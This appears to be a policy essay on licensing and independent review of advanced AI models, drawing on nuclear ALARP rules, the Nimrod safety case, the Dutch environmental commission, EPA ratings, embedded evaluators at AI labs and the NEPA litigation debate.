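Nuclear licensing is older. Parliament introduced it in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale in north-west England. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now grants the licences, with conditions that let it stop a project at several points, such as before construction or fuel loading, until it has agreed to the next step. It can also order a running plant to shut down.

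A regulator that looked only at a finished reactor would have to choose between accepting a flawed design and writing off billions of pounds. According to Buhl and colleagues, nuclear regulators therefore commonly comment on early drafts of the safety case, while changes are still cheap. But officials who have spent years helping to improve a document may find it hard to reject it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

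British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually write this as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit. An employer prosecuted under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

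The test can be written as a formula. Suppose a precaution costs C a year and lowers the yearly probability of an accident by Δp. If the accident would kill N people, society values preventing one death at v, and k is the factor at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, the developer may decline the precaution only if

C > k × v × N × Δp.

If an AI model might cause an event that kills 1,000 people, a safeguard that cuts the yearly probability of that event from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents 0.09 expected deaths a year. With v at £2 million and k at 10, the developer could decline the safeguard if it cost more than £1.8 million a year. If the true starting probability were 1 in 100 and the safeguard still removed nine-tenths of it, that limit would be £180 million a year. The developer and the regulator could therefore agree on the principle and still differ a hundredfold on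 how much spending it requires, because nobody knows the probability.

Feakins and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this difficulty, in which a model has a negligible chance of ending humanity. The severity would seem infinite, and so would the risk. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because the person responsible may accept a remaining risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. But if the loss is infinite, no cost would ever be disproportionate. Someone has to put a finite value on the catastrophe, or limit its probability in some other way, before ALARP can be used to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

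British regulators set such limits. Above an upper level, they normally treat a risk as unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below a much lower level, they seldom press for further reductions. ALARP mainly affects decisions about risks between the two levels. The figures below come from the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), and the last row repeats the limit in the five-line AI safety case.

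| Yearly risk | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accident at one nuclear site that kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| AI model causes an event that kills 1,000 people or more | 1 in 10 million | None given |

The nuclear figures are targets for the regulator's own inspectors and are not legally binding. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets them by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which have long operating records. An AI developer has no comparable list of components with known failure rates.

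### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaked fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The aircraft's safety case had rated a fire in that compartment as improbable.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had written the safety case with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE left more than 40 percent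 of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified, and didn't disclose those figures at the meeting where it presented its work as complete. The Ministry put a relatively junior official in charge of the task and supervised him too little. QinetiQ, the defence company hired as independent adviser, endorsed BAE's reports without reading them.

Haddon-Cave thought the fault was common in safety cases. They were too long, consultants wrote them with little help from the people who operated the equipment, and auditors checked that the author had followed the process but not whether the conclusions were right. He recommended short, readable documents, written as far as possible by the organisation that runs the system and focused on its main dangers. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would no longer start by assuming the system was safe. According to Feakins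 and colleagues, the Ministry was among the authorities that considered and rejected risk cases. They add that some AI researchers now propose using risk cases alongside safety cases, although risk cases were originally meant to replace them.

Critics of licensing can fairly cite the Nimrod disaster as proof that a mandatory safety case may create false confidence. However, no outside authority had to accept the Nimrod's safety case before the aircraft flew. The Ministry owned, operated and regulated the aircraft. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness regulator, and the Ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, though still within the department. The disaster is therefore stronger evidence against letting the customer judge a safety case than against letting an independent regulator do so.

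An independent regulator would not have helped if it had read as little as QinetiQ did. A regulator reviewing an AI safety case could first ask for the developer's full list of hazards, including those still unresolved, and for the tests that staff planned but did not finish before the release date. It could trace a few important claims back to the raw results, then question the engineers who trained the model without the people who wrote the safety case in the room. It should give little weight to the fact that earlier models caused no disaster, which was roughly the reasoning that reassured the Nimrod team. It also has to be willing to refuse a case because it is unreadable, since accepting a document that its staff cannot follow in effect hands the decision back to the developer.

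### What AI safety cases lack

Buhl and colleagues compare two ways of regulating AI developers. A regulator could write specific rules, such as a list of tests that every model must pass, or it could let developers choose their own methods and prove in a safety case that they have done enough. Rules are public and consistent, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has followed them. But a list of tests may be out of date within a year, and it gives developers no reason to do more than it requires. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit the most advanced models better, because the technology changes quickly and its developers are few, hold most of the expertise and can afford the cost. They would still use fixed rules for well-understood risks, and turn good practices into rules for later models of similar capability.

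They also concede that a safety case leaves more to the regulator's judgement, which makes favouritism easier and may let an inadequate case through. The document may be long, technical and secret, so the public cannot tell whether officials reviewed it properly. They suggest that the regulator publish its review guidance, explain individual decisions and submit to audits. Without these measures, licensing could give the public less opportunity to object than an impact statement does.

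A government could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases without taking any power to refuse them. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim measure that would let officials gain experience.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering tradition that produced the offshore and nuclear regimes, doubt that the documents AI researchers have sketched so far deserve to be called safety cases. They object mainly that most of these sketches begin with a finished model and ask whether it is safe to release, whereas engineers normally build a safety case from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that testers who fail to make it crash confirm only part of its safety. In AI, such decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build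 a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

They show what a fuller argument would look like for a model that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The model gets the relevant knowledge from its training data, and developers cannot remove all the dangerous material from such a large dataset. Further training can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but only imperfectly, so the developer adds another safeguard and records the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk or pay for more protection. A regulator could question each of these steps, including the choice of person.

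Other faults are easier to correct. In one published sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. Deciding what to include is also difficult. AI researchers mostly restrict their safety cases to catastrophes, which one framework defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage crosses that threshold, and who decides. If the developer decides, it can limit in advance what the regulator examines.

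The criticism also affects how a licence should be designed. If safety depends on decisions made during training, a single approval at release comes too late, as would inspecting a reactor only after it is built. Under the nuclear approach, the regulator would approve the training plan, then the model's use inside the company, then its public release. Internal use needs its own approval because a model can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it.

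### A power to stop

Britain has the technical staff for some of this work but no licensing authority for AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the institute "is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the developer's.

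The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework and made recommendations on each. Several of the gaps correspond to parts of the offshore regime. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, developers need not provide evidence of safety before release, and the government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also identified weak controls on companies' internal use of unreleased models and weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as models published for anyone to download. These gaps depend on one another, since a regulator needs both evidence about a model before its release and the power to stop that release.

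Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded to similar concerns in evidence to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He set out four principles for international discussion: human control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification and the use of AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He said that people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, but none of the principles as he stated them requires a developer to get permission first.

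A British licence would also have limited reach. An oil platform in the North Sea cannot move to another country to avoid its regulator, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading AI models, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could refuse to let these firms sell a model to British users, but it could not stop them from training it or releasing it elsewhere.

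### Refusing without an agreed threshold

If Parliament created an AI regulator with full powers and a developer submitted the five-line safety case, the regulator would have to decide whether the limit in the top claim is low enough, and whether the developer has shown that the model meets it. No government has settled the first question. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers trace each route from a hazard to actual harm and estimate its likelihood and severity. Independent experts would audit the estimates, and the regulator would compare them with limits set in advance. The paper leaves the limits to policymakers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept.

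A published limit would not make the second question easy. Most developers report what their models can do, but Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. It does not measure how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed or how much damage they would do. A developer could fill those gaps with favourable guesses and produce an estimate just below the limit. The regulator would then be arguing about the guesses, as it would without a limit.

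One alternative is to compare systems. Buhl and colleagues note that makers of self-driving cars commonly try to show that their cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Similarly, an AI regulator could ask whether a new model adds to the danger from models already available. This avoids estimating an absolute probability, but it treats the existing danger as acceptable, and a series of models that each added a little could raise the total substantially.

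A regulator can also refuse a case because its argument is defective. It can object that the developer ignored the risk that its model could be stolen, or left out a cheap safeguard that competitors use, without having a numerical limit on risk. British nuclear regulators largely worked this way at first. They licensed reactors for almost twenty years before publishing their first assessment principles in 1979. The Health and Safety Executive set out general levels of tolerable risk only in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station had asked for them. So a government can start licensing AI before it agrees on a risk threshold.

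But the nuclear inspectors could compare each design with established engineering practice, and AI has much less of it. Without a limit or settled practice, the regulator could reject a plainly bad case but could not tell a developer what would be good enough. It would also be more exposed to lawsuits alleging arbitrary treatment, and under pressure it might accept whatever the most careful developer was already doing.

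The choice becomes harder as models become more capable. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will no longer be able to argue that their models are too weak to do serious harm, and they see no established method of proving that a dangerous model is safe. They conclude that sufficiently advanced systems should not be deployed until developers can make an adequate safety case. If the burden of proof lies with the developer, a regulator would have to refuse every such model, including harmless ones, until the science improved.

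## The case for independent reviewers

A regulator with the power to refuse a safety case still needs people who can tell a good one from a bad one. Supporters of independent review doubt that courts or regulators will have enough such people. A judge will rarely catch a faulty groundwater survey. A regulator can question the survey, but it may have only one hydrologist for a whole region's mines and nobody who has trained an AI model. Supporters therefore want a standing body of experts to examine each important assessment and publish an opinion before anyone decides.

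An independent review body can call on the right specialist for each question without employing them all. Its members have not spent years negotiating with the applicant, and they have no decision of their own to defend. Its published opinion also helps others check the assessment. Residents can cite it in their comments, a regulator can base a refusal on it, and a judge may find it in the administrative record.

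Secrecy is another reason to use independent reviewers for AI. Much of what a developer knows would help thieves, rivals or attackers if it became public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that transparency alone cannot show outsiders which companies deserve trust. They want independent experts to examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

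### The Dutch commission

In 1987, the Netherlands set up a body of this kind, the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA). Consultancies usually write Dutch environmental reports for private companies or public authorities, and the NCEA advises on the quality of the information in them. It can also advise at the start on what a report should cover.

The commission's secretariat assembles a new working group for each report, with a chair, several experts and a technical secretary. The NCEA says it can draw on a pool of several hundred specialists. The experts are not commission employees, and in guidance on its work abroad, the NCEA (2025) says they act in a personal capacity and do not represent their employers. The technical secretary, a staff member, drafts the advice, but the chair and the experts decide what it contains.

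NCEA's *Protocol independence* (2025), also written for the work abroad, describes the selection. The chair and the technical secretary choose the experts, and the director assigns them after screening them for conflicts of interest. The authority that requested the advice learns their names and may object, but the secretariat takes the final decision. The protocol lists conflicts that a casual check would miss:

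- The expert's employer bid for work on the report within the past year, even if it lost.
- The expert is an ecologist, and the traffic department of the same consultancy supplied the report's traffic figures.
- The expert worked for the project's initiator within roughly the past five years.

A private applicant has no part in the choice.

Dutch law requires authorities to get expert advice on some assessments. The working group has, in principle, six weeks from the day the report opens for public inspection to give that advice. In other cases, an authority can choose to ask for advice and agree a deadline. It can also ask the group to consider the public's submissions, which usually takes about three more weeks. A Dutch authority can therefore have an expert opinion within weeks and before it decides, whereas a lawsuit can take years.

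The advice is not binding. NCEA's *The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment* explains that the authority decides whether a project goes ahead. If a working group found that a mine's survey omitted the dry season, the authority could still grant the permit, although objectors would have an expert opinion to use in challenging it.

The model also depends on how often authorities must request a review. NCEA's *Annual report 2015* records about 25 percent fewer Dutch advisory reports than in 2014. Parliament had made the advice mandatory in fewer cases, and authorities had had to pay for it since mid-2014. In 2023 the commission issued 60 mandatory reports and 79 voluntary ones, according to NCEA's *Annual report 2023*. Authorities evidently find the advice worth paying for, but one that expects a damaging opinion can choose not to request a voluntary review.

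### The EPA's ratings

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comments on other agencies' environmental impact statements under section 309 of the Clean Air Act. Its reviewers are civil servants paid from the federal budget, and the agency under review cannot choose them or decline the review. EPA's *Environmental Impact Statements; Notice of Availability* (2018), one of its weekly lists of new statements, directs readers to the comment letters.

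Starting in 1984, the EPA also rated each draft environmental impact statement, usually with a letter code and a number. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental advocacy group, reprinted the scale in *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements*.

| Letters: the project's effects | Number: the quality of the document |
|---|---|
| LO: lack of objections | 1: adequate |
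| EC: environmental concerns | 2: insufficient information |
| EO: environmental objections | 3: inadequate |
| EU: environmentally unsatisfactory | |

The EPA rated a project's environmental impact separately from the adequacy of the statement describing it. A thorough statement predicting that a mine would ruin a river could receive EU-1. If a less harmful mine's statement omitted the dry season, it might receive EC-2. A local reporter could tell from the rating whether the EPA objected to the mine or to the statement.

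Under the 1978 rules, the EPA had 25 days from the publication of the final statement to refer an unsatisfactory proposal to the Council on Environmental Quality, and the lead agency then had 25 days to respond. The Council could mediate, hold public hearings, publish recommendations or pass the dispute to the President. It could not cancel the project, so a referral worked mainly by bringing a disagreement between agencies to the White House's attention.

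Brittany Bolen, an EPA associate administrator, ended the ratings with a memo on 22 October 2018. Other agencies had complained that the EPA's regional offices graded inconsistently. According to NRDC, the EPA consulted the agencies it graded but not states, tribes, project sponsors or environmental groups. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN and Save EPA Oppose Ending NEPA Rating System* summarises a letter asking the EPA to keep the ratings until the public had commented on the change, and warning that dropping them would itself cause inconsistency.

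These accounts come from opponents of the change, but the law is clear enough. The EPA could abolish the ratings by memo because it had created them itself. It still had to publish comments and refer unsatisfactory projects, because Congress required both by statute, though the EPA predicted in the memo that referrals would be rare. A government that wants an AI reviewer to publish a plain verdict would be wise to require one by law.

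### Three designs for AI

Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that already test AI models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits its testing partnerships with both for concrete improvements to the company's systems. Such an institute can recruit specialists whom an ordinary regulator would struggle to attract, and it can consult intelligence agencies about who might misuse a model. But the British institute depends on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release.

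Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors instead, both commercial and non-profit. An accreditation programme would certify them, and a separate non-profit body would oversee them. This overseer could revoke an auditor's accreditation, so accreditation would work much like a licence. The model for the overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the overseer's standards, but the overseer could update them faster than a ministry could.

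A third design places the reviewers inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, describes assessors who work in the developer's offices and have access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. They could test internal systems, interview engineers, attend meetings and read incident reports. The developer would grant requests for further information unless it gave a specific reason for refusing.

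An embedded assessor can check more of the five-line safety case than a remote tester can. A reviewer who can only send questions to the model can do little more than rerun the tests in line 5. An embedded assessor can ask the engineers whether they believe the list of routes to disaster in line 3 is complete. The assessor can also examine how the company uses its models before release, which Charnock and colleagues treat as the first priority. They recommend continuous assessment because a developer's internal systems change too quickly for an occasional visit to give lasting assurance.

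| | Government institute | Accredited auditor | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer | The government, though the developer has to agree to the tests | The developer, on standard terms meant to stop it shopping for a lenient auditor | The developer, under terms agreed in advance |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Usually the developer, although Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently | An open question, but payment must not depend on the findings |
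| What the reviewer sees | The model, and whatever else the developer shares | Model internals, training processes, company records and staff, in proportion to the assurance sought | The systems, staff and documents available to the company's own risk assessors |
| What the reviewer publishes | Selected test results | A summary or redacted report | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions |
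| What follows a bad finding | The developer may fix the fault | The board and executives receive the full report, as do regulators in some cases | A senior safety employee must respond, and serious or unresolved concerns go to the board |

Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessors to the resident inspectors whom the US government stations at nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses. Those inspectors work for a public authority that the company cannot turn away, whereas an embedded AI assessor needs the company's invitation and has to negotiate the terms with it.

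### Terms in the first agreements

Both leading American developers promised this kind of access in September 2026. That month, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, that no AI company own or govern them, and that each company host several organisations with differing views.

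Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Their concern is reasonable, but information about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, so a right to redact trade secrets may also allow companies to remove evidence of risk.

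Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

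*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which show how finely such an agreement can divide control over what is published. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

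Critics told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access OpenAI gives outside assessors falls well short of what an employee has. The assessors have narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal messaging, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Advance approval is a serious restriction because the employee with the most to tell an assessor may be one managers would not have suggested.

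### Capture and the shortage of experts

Reviewers who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their reports. Working alongside a developer's staff for months can also lead them to do so, even without any thought of reward. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors between reviews, making them wait before joining a company they have assessed or one of its rivals, and having colleagues who stayed outside the company check their findings. Brundage and colleagues would apply waiting periods both to assessors joining companies and to company staff becoming assessors.

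These measures restrain the reviewer but leave the developer free to choose a more agreeable one next time. The Dutch system avoids this by giving the choice to the commission. An AI law could do the same by having a public body assign assessors to developers and collect their fees through a levy on the industry. The developer could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest, as Dutch authorities can, without having the final say. (How far payment by the author biases a review is a separate question, on which environmental consultants provide some evidence.)

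A public body can also be captured by those it reviews. The EPA dropped its ratings after the agencies it rated complained, and those agencies belonged to the same administration as the EPA. Private reviewers also attract political suspicion. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. The AI Evaluator Forum's answer is to have several organisations review the same company and publish their disagreements, so that readers don't have to trust any one of them.

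Independent review requires more reviewers, and few are available. The Dutch commission can exclude anyone who worked for a project's initiator in the past five years because it has hundreds of others to ask. In AI, many of the people who understand the most advanced models have recently worked for a company that builds them. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider a blanket exclusion impractical and prefer disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Security demands could further reduce the number of available reviewers, since the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

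The Dutch commission has faced a similar shortage abroad, where it often cannot find independent local experts. It lets a local specialist provide information about the site as a "resource person" without joining the working group. A panel reviewing an AI safety case could likewise draw on the knowledge of a developer's former engineers but leave the conclusions to others. Consortia would also help, because no single organisation would need to employ experts in all three of biology, computer security and model training. Steady demand should attract more people into the work over time, but if a government made reviews compulsory immediately, they would probably be rushed.

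### False reassurance

The Nimrod's independent adviser endorsed reports it had not read, and its name on them made the aircraft seem safer. An AI review can mislead more subtly if the public hears that outside experts spent months inside a company and assumes they approved of what they found. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection. Evaluators accept much of it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

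One remedy is to publish how much confidence a review deserves. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two. A favourable review today therefore has to leave open the possibility that the developer misled the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, the best of current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also recommend that each opinion lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the model.

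Detailed reports also offer protection, because they show readers what the assessors could not examine. Charnock and colleagues note that developers would take part more readily if they could block an unwelcome report, but recommend guaranteeing that they cannot. The assessors would also state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions, and the developer would have to publish its reasons for declining a recommendation.

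Even a frank report must reach someone with the power to act on it. The Dutch commission sends its advice to an authority before that authority decides on the project, and the EPA could take its objections to the White House. An embedded AI assessor reports first to the company under review. Charnock and colleagues would eventually let assessors take grave, unresolved concerns to a government body, but they expect this to make some developers less willing to take part. As long as participation is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can decline the next review.

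## The case against heavier checking

Critics of compulsory checking argue that the delays it causes do more harm than the errors it catches would. A developer can decline a voluntary review to avoid waiting, but not a compulsory one. Much of the critics' evidence comes from NEPA, which supporters of court review also rely on. The critics say that the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies write longer assessments but not more accurate ones, and that the delay stops good projects along with bad ones.

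### Why assessments grow

Suppose an official at the Bureau of Land Management is editing the impact statement for a mine. If the official leaves out a topic, a judge can easily notice and may rule that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. Adding ten unnecessary pages carries no such risk, and other people do most of the work of writing and reading them, so the official adds them. The official does the same for every topic that a hostile commenter mentions. The extra pages don't make the groundwater forecast more accurate, and a judge who defers to the agency's scientists will rarely detect a wrong forecast.

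From 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality's rules said that a final environmental impact statement should normally run to fewer than 150 pages. The Council found that those finished between 2013 and 2018 averaged 661 pages. Congress added page limits to the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023, but they exclude citations and appendices, according to *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Progress. An agency can therefore meet the limit by moving material into appendices.

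Lawsuits can't be the only cause of this growth. Haddon-Cave, who investigated the Nimrod crash, complained that British military safety cases were also too long, and the people who wrote them had no comparable reason to expect a legal challenge. People who fear blame for an omission may pad a document no matter who will read it.

IFP's main concern is that a company cannot predict whether anyone will sue, how long the case will last or whether a judge will halt the work. Lenders charge more to cover that risk, and some companies never propose projects that would have been worth building. A company that loses in court may have to wait for a new review, which opponents can then challenge. The Cardinal-Hickory Creek power line was designed to connect 161 renewable energy projects to the grid. Judges halted it twice within five years, although it had a full impact statement.

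NEPA governs only procedure, so a project's merits don't affect whether an agency has violated it. Opponents of a wind farm can use the same legal arguments as opponents of a coal mine. Until December 2026, a judge could weigh the public interest before halting work, and the disruption before cancelling a permit, but even a valuable project might have spent years in court by the time the judge did so.

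### The Surry-Skiffes Creek power line

Dominion Energy, a Virginia electricity company, spent more than seven years getting permission for a high-voltage line across the James River. The line would bring nuclear power to 600,000 people as coal plants closed to comply with clean-air rules. It needed 17 steel towers in the river, some of them 295 feet tall, and Dominion needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to build them. The Corps considered nearly thirty alternatives and granted the permit in 2017, and conservation groups sued.

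Dominion switched the line on in February 2019. Three days later, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Corps had violated NEPA, cancelled the permit and ordered a full environmental impact statement. The court objected in part to the Corps's use of photographs with the planned towers superimposed, which commenters had called inadequate for judging the effect on the view. By the time of the ruling, the towers had been built and their actual effect on the view was visible.

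The plaintiffs argued that the towers had to come down. IFP points out that if the Corps then confirmed the route, Dominion would have had to rebuild them in the same place. The appeals court later left the remedy to a district judge, who let the line run while the Corps did the new study. The Corps was still working on the study in February 2026, and the same groups may sue again when it is finished.

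The case is good evidence that cancelling a permit makes little sense once a project is running, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the critics' argument. The Corps lost because it had written only a short environmental assessment for towers within sight of historic Jamestown, over the objections of the National Park Service and others. Most of the seven years had passed before anyone sued. A district judge then refused to halt construction in 2017, reasoning that the towers could be removed if the Corps lost, and Dominion finished the line while the case was pending.

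### How often people sue, and how long it takes

Critics and defenders cite very different litigation rates because they count different projects. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), John Ruple and Kayla Race collected 1,499 court cases from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that plaintiffs challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. But nearly all NEPA decisions are exclusions for routine actions that few people would want to contest. Joule Post cites a July 2025 study by the economic research institute Resources for the Future that covered only solar and wind projects with a completed full impact statement. Opponents had sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. The usual figure of less than 1 percent is correct for NEPA decisions as a whole, but it greatly understates the risk for a wind project that needs a full impact statement.

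Several other datasets cover delays and results. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours reform, reviewed a decade of appeals. The *2024 Annual NEPA Report* (Nicholson, Danko and colleagues, 2025) compiles figures for an association of environmental professionals. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) covers the months after the Supreme Court told judges, in *Seven County*, to defer more to agencies.

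| Figures from | Sample | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future | Solar and wind projects with a full impact statement | 53 months to reach operation if somebody sued, 38 if nobody did | Contested projects may be slower anyway, and the times leave out any project that a lawsuit killed |
| Breakthrough Institute | 387 NEPA cases decided by appeals courts, 2013–2022 | For energy projects, agencies won 71 percent of cases and the average delay was 3.9 years | Leaves out lawsuits that ended before an appeal, which were probably shorter |
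| IFP | Cases about full impact statements | Agencies win about 80 percent; even then, the median time from approval to final ruling is nearly two years | Work may continue during that time |
| Nicholson and colleagues, rulings | 26 appeals court rulings in 2024 | Agencies won 19, lost 3 and had mixed results in 3 | A single year, and the listed outcomes add up to only 25 |
| Nicholson and colleagues, timing | Final impact statements issued in 2024 | Average of 4.4 years from the notice of intent, median of 2.8 | No comparable figures exist for short assessments |
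| Bloomberg Government | Rulings from late May 2025 to March 2026 | Three courts vacated an agency action | Gives no total number of rulings |

If lawsuits caused the whole 15-month gap in the first row, they added an average of about 5 months across all the solar projects and 7.5 months across all the wind projects. The Breakthrough Institute's 3.9 years is much longer partly because only the most stubborn disputes reach an appeals court. The institute also counted all the time from the end of the environmental review to the end of the lawsuit, during which a company may build, as Dominion did.

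The median environmental impact statement issued in 2024 took 2.8 years to complete, and nobody could sue over it until it was finished. Critics plausibly attribute part of that time to fear of litigation, but nobody has measured how much. Defenders blame a shortage of staff. Brown (2026), in *The American Prospect*, cites a study of 41,000 Forest Service decisions that supports them, and a former White House official who recalled that a lack of archaeologists held up the Bureau of Land Management. Congress provided $1 billion for environmental review staff and related needs in 2022, then took back the unspent part in 2025. Energy projects also wait for grid connections. Joule Post cites a median of about 4.5 years from requesting a connection to starting operation for projects built between 2018 and 2024, so some would have opened no sooner even if nobody had been able to sue.

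Agencies win most of these lawsuits. (Nicholson and colleagues put the success rate at 81 percent for 2024, although 19 out of 26 is 73 percent.) Critics see projects delayed by lawsuits that mostly fail. Defenders can reply that agencies win because the threat of a lawsuit made them write sound documents. The success rate cannot show which side is right, because plaintiffs choose which decisions to challenge, and the data leave out weak assessments that agencies repair before anyone sues.

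The legal threat had already shrunk before Congress acted in December 2026. Bloomberg Government reports that judges mostly upheld agencies after *Seven County*, and that the D.C. Circuit wrote that "the era of searching NEPA Review is over". Plaintiffs kept suing but looked for omissions instead of disputing an agency's methods. They won against two Forest Service logging projects. The Service had concluded that the work would not significantly affect grizzly bears, although it had not established where it would build dozens of miles of roads. Even a deferential judge can recognize that omission, because assessing a road's effect requires knowing where it will go.

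### Whether review improves projects

Delay would be justified if it led to better projects, but the evidence on whether it does is poor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that most agencies did not routinely track what their NEPA reviews cost, and that information about the benefits was largely qualitative, consisting mainly of officials' own accounts of how a review had helped.

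Dan Farber, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Brown that NEPA has usefully pushed developers to reduce the damage their projects do, even when it doesn't stop the projects. The choice between a short assessment and a full statement gives applicants a strong incentive to do this. If a mining company moves its waste heap away from a river, the agency may be able to conclude that no significant effect remains, and the company avoids a process that often takes years. Because the improvement happens before the agency decides, it doesn't appear in the litigation statistics. But Farber also said that researchers have not systematically studied whether such measures work.

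Surry-Skiffes Creek illustrates this difficulty. Dominion agreed to spend about $90 million to offset the line's effects on the river and on historic sites, but it did so mainly under a separate historic preservation law, so the agreement cannot be credited entirely to NEPA. The size of the fund also does not show how much the area gained.

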